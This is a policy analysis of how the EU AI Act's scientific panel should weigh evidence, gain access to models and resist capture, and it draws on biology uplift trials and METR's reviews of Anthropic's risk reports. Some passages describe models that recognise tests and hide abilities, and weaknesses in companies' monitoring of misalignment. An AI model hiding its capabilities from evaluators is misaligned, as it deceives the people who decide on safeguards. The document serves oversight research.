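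The rule counts only the harm that an action would avert, which can be far less than the harm the model could do. If thousands of people have already downloaded the model, withdrawing it might avert only €100 million of harm, so withdrawal would not be worth €480 million even if the danger were certain.

The rule is also too easy to satisfy when the possible harm is very large. If a model might cause €1 trillion of damage and withdrawal would prevent all of it, the break-even probability falls to about 0.05%, and almost anyone can imagine a scenario that likely. The panel should therefore have to explain how the harm would happen, not only how bad it would be.

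Other industries set numerical limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable. Engineers can estimate such risks from long records of similar machines, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, and to help set capability thresholds in advance. The cost rule is likewise better for deciding beforehand how much evidence each step needs than for computing an answer about one model.

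### What a positive test means

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts review 1,000 models and 2% of them are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones. A flagged model has a 16 in 114 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%.

Even if a test catches 80% of dangerous models and has a modest false alarm rate, most of the models it flags will be safe, because safe models are far more common.

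The experts then give the 114 flagged models a second test, which also catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones. If the two tests' mistakes are independent, the second test flags about 13 of the 16 dangerous models and 5 of the 98 safe ones, so a model that both tests flag has about a 72% chance of being dangerous.

| Evidence | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
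|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 in the group | 980 in the group | 2% |
| One test | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Two independent tests | 12.8 | 4.9 | 72% |
| Two tests with a shared flaw | 12.8 | 49 | 21% |

One positive result would justify an evaluation or extra safeguards under the invented costs above, and two independent ones would justify withdrawal.

The answer also depends on how the experts chose the models. Suppose 10% of the reviewed models were dangerous because the experts looked only at those that had already worried somebody. One positive result would then mean a 47% chance that the model was dangerous. An alert should therefore explain why the panel looked at the model, as well as what the test found.

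### When two tests share a flaw

In the last row of the table, the second test still wrongly flags 5% of all safe models, or 49 of the 980, but the first test also flagged all 49 because both tests make the same mistake. A second positive result therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 14% to 21%. Someone who combined the two tests' error rates as if their errors were independent would calculate 72% and might withdraw a model that is probably safe.

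Two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, use questions that experts wrote in technical language. High scores on both show that a model can answer an expert's questions, but not that it can help a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. A high score on the second therefore adds little evidence about that danger.

Flaws shared by both tests can also cause them to miss dangerous models. In the invented example, a model that passes both tests has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous if the tests fail independently. If the second test misses the same four dangerous models as the first, the chance is about 1 in 200. This could easily happen with models that recognise when they are being tested, since a model that hides an ability in one test will probably hide it in the next.

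A second piece of evidence is more useful to experts if it could be wrong for different reasons than the first. After a high benchmark score, for example, a report of someone misusing the model usually helps more than another benchmark result.

### The EU's wording

To send an alert, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk.

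"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and the drafters used stronger words when they wanted more evidence. Under Article 93, in the AI Act Service Desk's edition, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This matches the ladder, in which suspicion is enough to examine a model but requiring new safeguards takes a test result.

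The article fits the ladder less well at the top step, restricting or withdrawing a model. It sets no standard of evidence for that step beyond the requirement that every measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it requires less proof for the harshest step than for a milder one. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

"Concrete identifiable risk" is harder to interpret. Read strictly, it requires the panel to have signs that harm is happening or about to happen. But it could also mean that the panel only has to describe a specific danger by saying what the model can do, who might use it and what harm could result.

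The modest reading fits the rest of the Act better. Springlex's *Article 79 Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems* reproduces the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under that definition, a grave harm can be a risk even if it is unlikely. The recital on alerts, in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), describes investigations as a possible result of an alert. If the panel had to prove the danger before issuing an alert, there would be little left to investigate.

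Even on that reading, the phrase sometimes requires more than early evidence can show. If testers got a model to write a working attack on hospital software, the panel could easily name the risk. That would be harder with a model that behaved differently whenever it detected signs of a test. Such behavior would be a good reason to investigate, but nobody could yet identify the harm or show that it would reach the whole Union.

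The Article 51 ground avoids this problem for the most capable models, because the panel can cite test scores and user numbers, which are often available within days of release. But a moderately capable model with a worrying, unexplained behavior could meet neither ground.

The panel still needs evidence about capability and reach when it chooses the concrete-risk ground. Article 52, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, lets the Commission designate a model after an alert on that ground, but the Commission must base its decision on criteria such as the model's size and number of users. Article 90 doesn't stop the panel from arguing both grounds in one alert, and the panel should do so whenever it can.

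The AI Office could also raise the standard in practice by requesting more information, because the implementing regulation doesn't say how much evidence is enough to "substantiate" an alert. If the Office kept asking for test results that only the developer had, the panel would in effect have to prove its case before anyone investigated it.

### Incidents and repeatable tests

A real incident is hard to dismiss as unrealistic, and a few distinctive ones can be enough to justify an alert, as in the American vaccine pause. But for the worst dangers, an alert has to come before the first incident.

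Repeatable tests, such as benchmarks, produce results within days, and anyone with access to the model can check them. However, they become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer reveal anything about new models. The tasks that are still informative are mostly difficult, and recent gains have been concentrated in tasks that experts think matter for real risks.

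Benchmarks used to be most useful for ruling danger out, because a model that knew less virology than a virologist probably couldn't replace one. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher writing for METR (2026). A score that high can't rule danger out, but it doesn't establish danger either, because a beginner using the model might still fail in a real laboratory.

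### The 2026 biology trial

The best way to settle that question is to test beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

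Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work through tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

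Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

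The trial found no significant benefit from AI access, but so few people in either group succeeded that it could have missed a real one. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

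That is good evidence against a huge effect from those models, and it would have been a poor basis for withdrawing any of them. But an alert about one of them could still have been reasonable. The trial couldn't rule out that a model made a dangerous task twice as easy, and a model that did so would be well worth investigating. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

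The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. That cost is not unusual, since LAB-Bench cost an estimated $2.9 million. The time is a bigger problem, because companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, and the results came out in February 2026, almost six months after it ended.

In November 2026, researchers from the nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments for the assembly task. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested a 21% success rate at the hands-on step. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both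 the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%.

Choosing the fragments is computer work, and the models often gave bad advice about it. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. However, the people who failed at choosing fragments might also have failed at the lab work.

Requiring a human trial before an alert would make nearly every alert too late. Trials are more useful for interpreting quicker tests. In a post, METR proposes running a trial about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between. Adding another model to a trial adds little to its cost once the participants are there. METR limits this proposal to models whose release a company can at least partly reverse, because six months is a long time to wait if anyone can download the model.

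### Pooling expert judgement

When tests are inconclusive, the panel will have to rely partly on its members' judgement. The biology trial was an unusual chance to check such judgement against a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

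| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, which may have been because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small and this was a single trial, but the result still suggests that specialists on a panel could know their subject well and misjudge what other people can do with a model.

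Combining more opinions wouldn't have fixed this. Averages and medians cancel out errors that point in different directions, but most of these forecasters' estimates were too high, just as two tests with a shared flaw can be wrong in the same way.

Some methods of gathering expert judgments work better than asking everyone in a meeting. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates privately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This makes it harder for a senior or confident member to sway the others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

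New evidence and other people's estimates can bring experts' forecasts closer together. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the forecasters gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, and the closer agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

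The forecasters also estimated the risk if a future trial found that AI access made beginners five times as likely to succeed. Their median probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. For an outbreak that does $1 trillion in damage, that increase adds $4 billion to the expected damage in one year. This figure is rough and covers AI models in general, but even a small increase in probability can justify a costly response.

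The panel's majority vote discards much of this information. Suppose all 60 members think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. None of them will vote yes if asked whether the model is dangerous, but all of them will if asked whether the chance is above 1%. Since an alert needs only a low probability, the panel should collect numerical estimates first and then vote on whether they are high enough.

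### When a developer can't rule a danger out

A developer's admission that it can't rule out a danger, such as Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4, is also evidence, but it is weak on its own because nobody can rule out a danger in an untested model. It is stronger when the developer has run demanding tests, the model has done well on them, and experts can describe how someone might use the ability.

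In the invented group of models, suppose developers admit they cannot rule out danger for 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones. This admission raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 6%. That is enough to justify seeking documents and an evaluation, but not compulsory safeguards or withdrawal.

But if such admissions regularly led to alerts, companies would have a reason to test less or write more confidently. The panel could reduce this temptation by also treating missing or weak tests as a reason for concern.

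### Precaution and the burden of proof

People who favour precaution want the developer to show that a model is safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety and erring on the side of safety when evidence is limited. It also recommends adopting "good, not perfect" thresholds now rather than waiting for better ones. The developer usually has the best evidence and can most easily produce more. If the authority had to prove danger, the developer would benefit from leaving difficult questions unanswered.

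The case against precaution is that a developer can never prove a model is free of every danger. If an authority blocked every model that failed the first invented test, it would stop about six safe models for each dangerous one. A large company could pay for a $1.9 million trial to clear its model, but a university group probably couldn't. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

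A safeguard such as a filter may refuse legitimate biologists as well as weapon makers. But METR's post argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, since good ones take months to develop and early use helps reduce wrongful refusals. Preparing safeguards is much less burdensome than withholding a model, so it needs less evidence.

The AI Act already divides the burden of proof at its compute threshold. A provider above the threshold has to justify an exemption, while the panel has to give reasons for an alert about a model below it. This is a sensible starting point, because most small models are harmless and their developers shouldn't have to prove it.

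The burden of proof should shift as the case proceeds. Once the panel has given a specific reason for concern, the developer should have to answer it, because it holds the test results and usage records. To withdraw the model, the authority should have to show that the danger is likely enough to justify the loss. But if a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's parameters, the authority should be able to ask for a short delay on weaker evidence, because a delay does little harm compared with a mistake that nobody can undo.

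## What must the experts be allowed to see?

Experts can sometimes show that a model is dangerous by using the same version as everyone else. They need deeper access to conclude that a model is safe, to find out how often it has misbehaved, or to examine one that the company hasn't released.

### Levels of access

If a public chatbot writes a working attack on hospital software, testers know the model has that ability, but if it refuses, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped the answer. They can find out only by testing a version without safeguards. For other questions, they need records that only the developer has.

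| What the experts see | What they can establish | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That the model has a dangerous ability, if it displays one, and how easily users can get around the safeguards | Whether a model that refuses lacks the ability |
| The model without its safeguards | Roughly what it could do for someone who got past them | Whether it is hiding an ability |
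| Its weights and training records | Whether more training brings out hidden abilities, how much compute the developer used, and whether it trained the model on the tests | What happens when people use the model |
| Incident logs | How often the model has misbehaved, and how quickly the company noticed | Anything the company failed to record |
| Models used only inside the company | Whether the company has something more dangerous than what it sells | How the public would use such a model |

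Weights are another name for a model's parameters. Even a developer that publishes them usually keeps its training records and incident logs to itself.

Training records help experts interpret good test results. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

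Access to internal models matters because a company's best model may not be on sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered an internal model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and someone who tested only Anthropic's products would have missed it. Outsiders sometimes get this access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish.

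### What Articles 91 and 92 allow

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These documents are less useful for models below the compute threshold. Most providers must record how they trained a model, on what data and with how much compute, but only providers of models with systemic risk must also document their safety evaluations. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep any of these records unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission could therefore ask for the documents on an efficient open model and find that the developer never wrote them.

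Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when documents aren't enough to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission can require access through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model) or other technical means, including source code. This power probably covers the weights and a version without safeguards, though a provider could dispute that.

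Read literally, the power to investigate systemic risks applies only to models already classified as having systemic risk. To investigate a model below the threshold, the AI Office might have to designate it first, using whatever evidence it already has, or rely on its power to check compliance.

The European Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do the evaluation. Appointed panel members would get access that they can't demand for themselves. But the Commission's rules for the panel require it to take a member off a current panel task if the appointment could affect the member's impartiality. A virologist who tested a model for the Commission might then have to stop working on the panel's own alert about that model.

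### Voting on unseen documents

The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider if a third of its members agree. Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may then read them, for a limited time. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

An alert needs 31 votes when the panel is full. Even if all three readers vote for it, at least 28 votes must come from members who haven't seen the documents.

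The readers probably can't brief their colleagues. The European Commission's regulation forbids members to divulge confidential information from their work. It doesn't specify whether telling another member counts, but the strict limit on who may read the documents suggests that it does. The rapporteur must also promise to use the documents only for the purpose stated in the request. If the panel requested documents to help design a test, and those documents revealed an unexpected danger, the rapporteur might need new permission to use them in an alert.

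The other members could reasonably give weight to three colleagues who agree. But the three would have read the same documents, chosen by the same company, so an omission could mislead them all.

The AI Office receives the documents before the panel does, so it can check the readers' claims. An alert would still be useful because it would force the Office to make a decision about evidence it might otherwise not act on. It is odd, though, that the people who must be persuaded first can't see the documents.

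### METR's October 2026 review

The evaluator METR has already reviewed a company's safety case using evidence the public couldn't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend).

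The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

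The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who had read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring, however carefully they read. Most of the EU panel's members would be in the same position when voting on an alert based on company documents.

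The withheld examples didn't change the overall verdict, and the reviewers did no testing of their own. So the case is good evidence that redactions can bias a reader's view of one safeguard, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a dangerous model.

### Informing the other 57 members

A secure reading room would let members read documents on site without taking copies, which would be much safer than sending them to 60 people across Europe and beyond. But the regulation limits both who may read the documents and how, so the Commission would have to amend it first.

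The panel could probably use vetted summaries under the current rules. The three readers would describe what the documents show, and the AI Office would remove any secrets before the vote. The main danger is that an accurate summary can still mislead. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

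The difference mattered to people who had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Summaries can also contain plain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous Risk Report in May, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Later evidence from elsewhere led METR to accept the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

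The panel's readers should therefore write the summary themselves, and the AI Office should check it only for secrets. The readers should also say how much of their case depends on what they left out. Similarly, METR can already disclose whether Anthropic has redacted a review and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the redactions created a false impression.

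A smaller cleared group would solve more of the problem. The Commission could let ten vetted members read everything and decide, by six votes, on alerts that rely on confidential documents. Every voter would then know the evidence. This too would need an amendment, because the regulation requires a majority of the whole panel. Summaries are the better choice for now, since the first alert may come before any amendment.

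### Embedded evaluation

Some companies have begun to let outsiders work among their staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes embedded evaluation as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) says the company has started to give a METR team this kind of access. The team has company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but it can still require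 redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR had already spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

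Outsiders can't check much of that work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even a company that gives evaluators broad access can withdraw it for a single subject.

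Working inside a company helps evaluators find problems that its documents wouldn't reveal. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents for three weeks. They found several weaknesses and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this.

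On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but argues that the assessors get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Companies evidently differ in how much access they give "embedded" assessors.

The AI Office is trying to define what access outside evaluators should get and who should qualify for it. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts were broadly positive but raised some concerns. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, says that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and in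 testing, and should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

On 27 November the Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. Its questions include whether evaluators should see training data, deployment logs and incident records, how long they should stay, how to settle disputes over whether to widen an assessment, and when a provider may redact or delay a report.

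This work concerns models with systemic risk, so it will do little for a model that nobody has yet classified. Panel members may also be unable to make up for this by becoming embedded evaluators, because the panel's rules bar them from any contract with a provider that could affect their independence, and a provider would normally want a contract before letting them in.

### Testing without permission

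Researchers who test a closed model without the company's permission have little legal protection. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a company can close the account of a researcher whose tests do this.

In the United States, a company might also threaten to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But this policy doesn't stop private lawsuits. It also covers only the search for security flaws, so it may not protect a biologist testing whether a chatbot gives good advice on growing viruses.

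In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a specific exemption from the law against breaking digital locks for research into bias and other harmful AI outputs. It reasoned that the main obstacles to such research came from companies' control over their own services, which an exemption wouldn't change. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027. California's SB 53 doesn't help either, because its protections cover only certain employees.

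The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as following the company's disclosure policy and not deliberately disrupting its service. But the promise comes with a scheme in which the company chooses who gets access, and it covers only models with systemic risk, so it probably wouldn't protect a student who tested a small company's biology model uninvited.

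Panel members have no special immunity when they test a closed model on their own initiative. A rule that protects good-faith testing and requires testers to report dangerous findings privately first would help panel members and the outside researchers whose results they might cite. Open-weight models are much easier to test, because testers don't need an account that the developer could close.

### Trade secrets, security and dangerous details

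Developers have good reasons to limit what they show and to whom. A rival could copy a training method, and anyone who stole the weights could keep them forever. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon might help someone else design one.

Companies can address much of the security concern by having evaluators work in the company's offices, on its equipment. The evaluators then don't need to take away the weights, and the company can record what they open. For the panel, the European Commission's regulation adds secure transmission, signed declarations and a written plan for handling the documents. EU law also binds panel members to professional secrecy after they leave.

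Trade secrets are harder to separate from evidence of danger. METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions targeted information that could speed up other AI developers. That aim is legitimate, and safety campaigners might share it, but the same information could show that the company's own progress was dangerously fast.

Members who vote on an alert need to know how capable the model is and how sure the testers are, but they rarely need to see the dangerous instructions it produced. The American biosecurity board made the same distinction when it first advised publishing the bird flu papers without the methods.

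All these concerns are much stronger reasons to keep evidence from the public than from the AI Office, which must protect confidential information. Contracts should therefore let embedded evaluators give the Office whatever the company removes from the published report. In its questions for the January workshop, the Office asks what evaluators may publish and how they should mark redactions, but not whether they may give a regulator the unredacted findings.

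## How can a panel be captured, and what prevents it?

A panel is captured when its judgement shifts towards the interests of the companies it oversees, the officials who appoint it or anyone else with a stake in the result. A captured panel may keep quiet about a dangerous model or raise an alarm about a safe one. The EU's scientific panel is fairly well protected against members who work for AI companies, but much less protected against influence from the Commission, which appoints and pays the members and receives their alerts.

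### Money from industry

The best evidence on financial conflicts of interest comes from the committees of outside experts that advise the FDA on new drugs, because the agency publishes members' votes and many of their financial ties. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 1,379 members who voted between 1997 and 2011. On average, a member had about a 52% chance of voting the way the drug's sponsor wanted. The chance was about 63% for members with financial ties only to the sponsor, and about 84% for those who sat on the sponsor's advisory board and no competitor's.

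Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias, possibly because an expert who takes money from many companies doesn't depend on any one of them. The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already like their drugs. Either way, a member who works with only one company deserves more suspicion than one who works with several.

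Biased votes don't always change the result. Public Citizen, a consumer group, analysed 221 FDA advisory committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the group found only a weak relationship between conflicts of interest and votes, and excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that a later paper reached a similar conclusion.

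A close vote can be different. In February 2005, an FDA committee of 32 experts considered whether two painkillers linked to heart attacks should be sold. *The New York Times* reported a week later that ten of the experts had recently consulted for the makers of such drugs.

| Drug | Full committee, for and against | Without the ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib (Vioxx) | 17–15 | 8–14 |
| Valdecoxib (Bextra) | 17–13 | 8–12 |

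The committee only advised, and neither drug stayed on the market. But nine of the ten voted for each drug, and their votes changed the majority both times. An AI alert that needs 31 of 60 votes could fail by a similarly narrow margin.

The usual rules overlook some ties to drug companies. FDA committees also include patient and consumer representatives, who rarely take company money themselves but often help run charities that do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded, and at 11% the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties affected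 votes.

### Rofecoxib and pressure from managers

Experts can also come under pressure from the body they work for. In 2004 David Graham, a safety reviewer at the FDA, led a study of about 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan. It found that high doses of rofecoxib roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease. Graham wanted to conclude that doctors should stop prescribing those doses.

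That November, he told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions before he presented them at a conference. He said one manager argued that he should change them because the FDA wasn't planning a warning against high doses. Merck had withdrawn the drug on 30 September, after one of its own trials found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it.

The FDA replied that Graham's managers had questioned his draft as part of normal scientific review and that he had revised it voluntarily. That may be true, and managers should speak up when they think a finding is weak. But the argument Graham described was about whether his conclusions agreed with the agency's existing plans, not about the quality of his data, and a reviewer who must agree with those plans can't warn the agency that they are wrong.

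The FDA's structure made this more likely. The office that had approved rofecoxib also decided whether to restrict it, while Graham's office could only advise. In 2006, GAO found that the agency had no clear process for resolving disagreements between the two. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so it has less to defend. But an alert about a model it has already looked at could still embarrass it.

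### Hopes of a future job

An expert may go easy on a company in the hope of a later job or payment from it. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. In 2018, the journal *Science* traced payments to 107 doctors who had served on FDA committees and found that 40 later received more than $10,000 from the makers of drugs they had voted on or from competitors.

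These figures show that rewards are common, but not that anyone earned them by being lenient. Evidence from other agencies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had, on average, enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill.

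The difference may depend on what the future employer wants. A law firm wants a lawyer who can win hard cases, while a company that applies for patents may prefer an examiner who grants them. AI companies could want tough or lenient experts. They hire people who are good at finding flaws in models, but a scientist who had publicly called for an investigation of a company might reasonably doubt that it would hire them.

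### Dependence on companies for information

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its co-operation. METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant amounts of free access to the companies' models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this free access as an example.

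A company could withdraw a tester's access after a harsh report, leaving the tester with much less to publish. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI show that a tester can still criticize a company it depends on for access. But the reviews are weak evidence that this dependence has no effect, because outsiders can't see what an evaluator decided not to investigate.

The EU panel depends less directly on companies because it must get their documents through the AI Office. This protects members if they displease a company, but it makes them depend on the Office instead.

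### Rivals and campaigners

Most conflict-of-interest rules try to stop experts from being too kind to a company. Other people may want an expert to be too harsh.

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, suggested in *The Lancet* that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. He didn't disclose that he was being paid by lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers, who eventually gave him more than £400,000. He had also applied for a patent on a possible rival vaccine. The share of young children in England who got the combined vaccine fell from about 92% to 80%. *The Lancet* didn't retract the paper until 2010.

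Rival AI companies have similar reasons to encourage an alert. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and recommended that allied countries ban Chinese models that created security risks. The concern may have been sincere, but OpenAI would also gain customers from such a ban. If a company sent the panel a dossier on a competitor's model, the panel would need to repeat the tests itself.

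An expert's ties to a rival company can also undo an official decision. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a decision to refuse a medicine, because one of the experts consulted had worked on a competing product. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), warned that AI companies could get decisions overturned in the same way if the panel wasn't objectively impartial. A company would probably challenge the designation that followed an alert rather than the alert itself.

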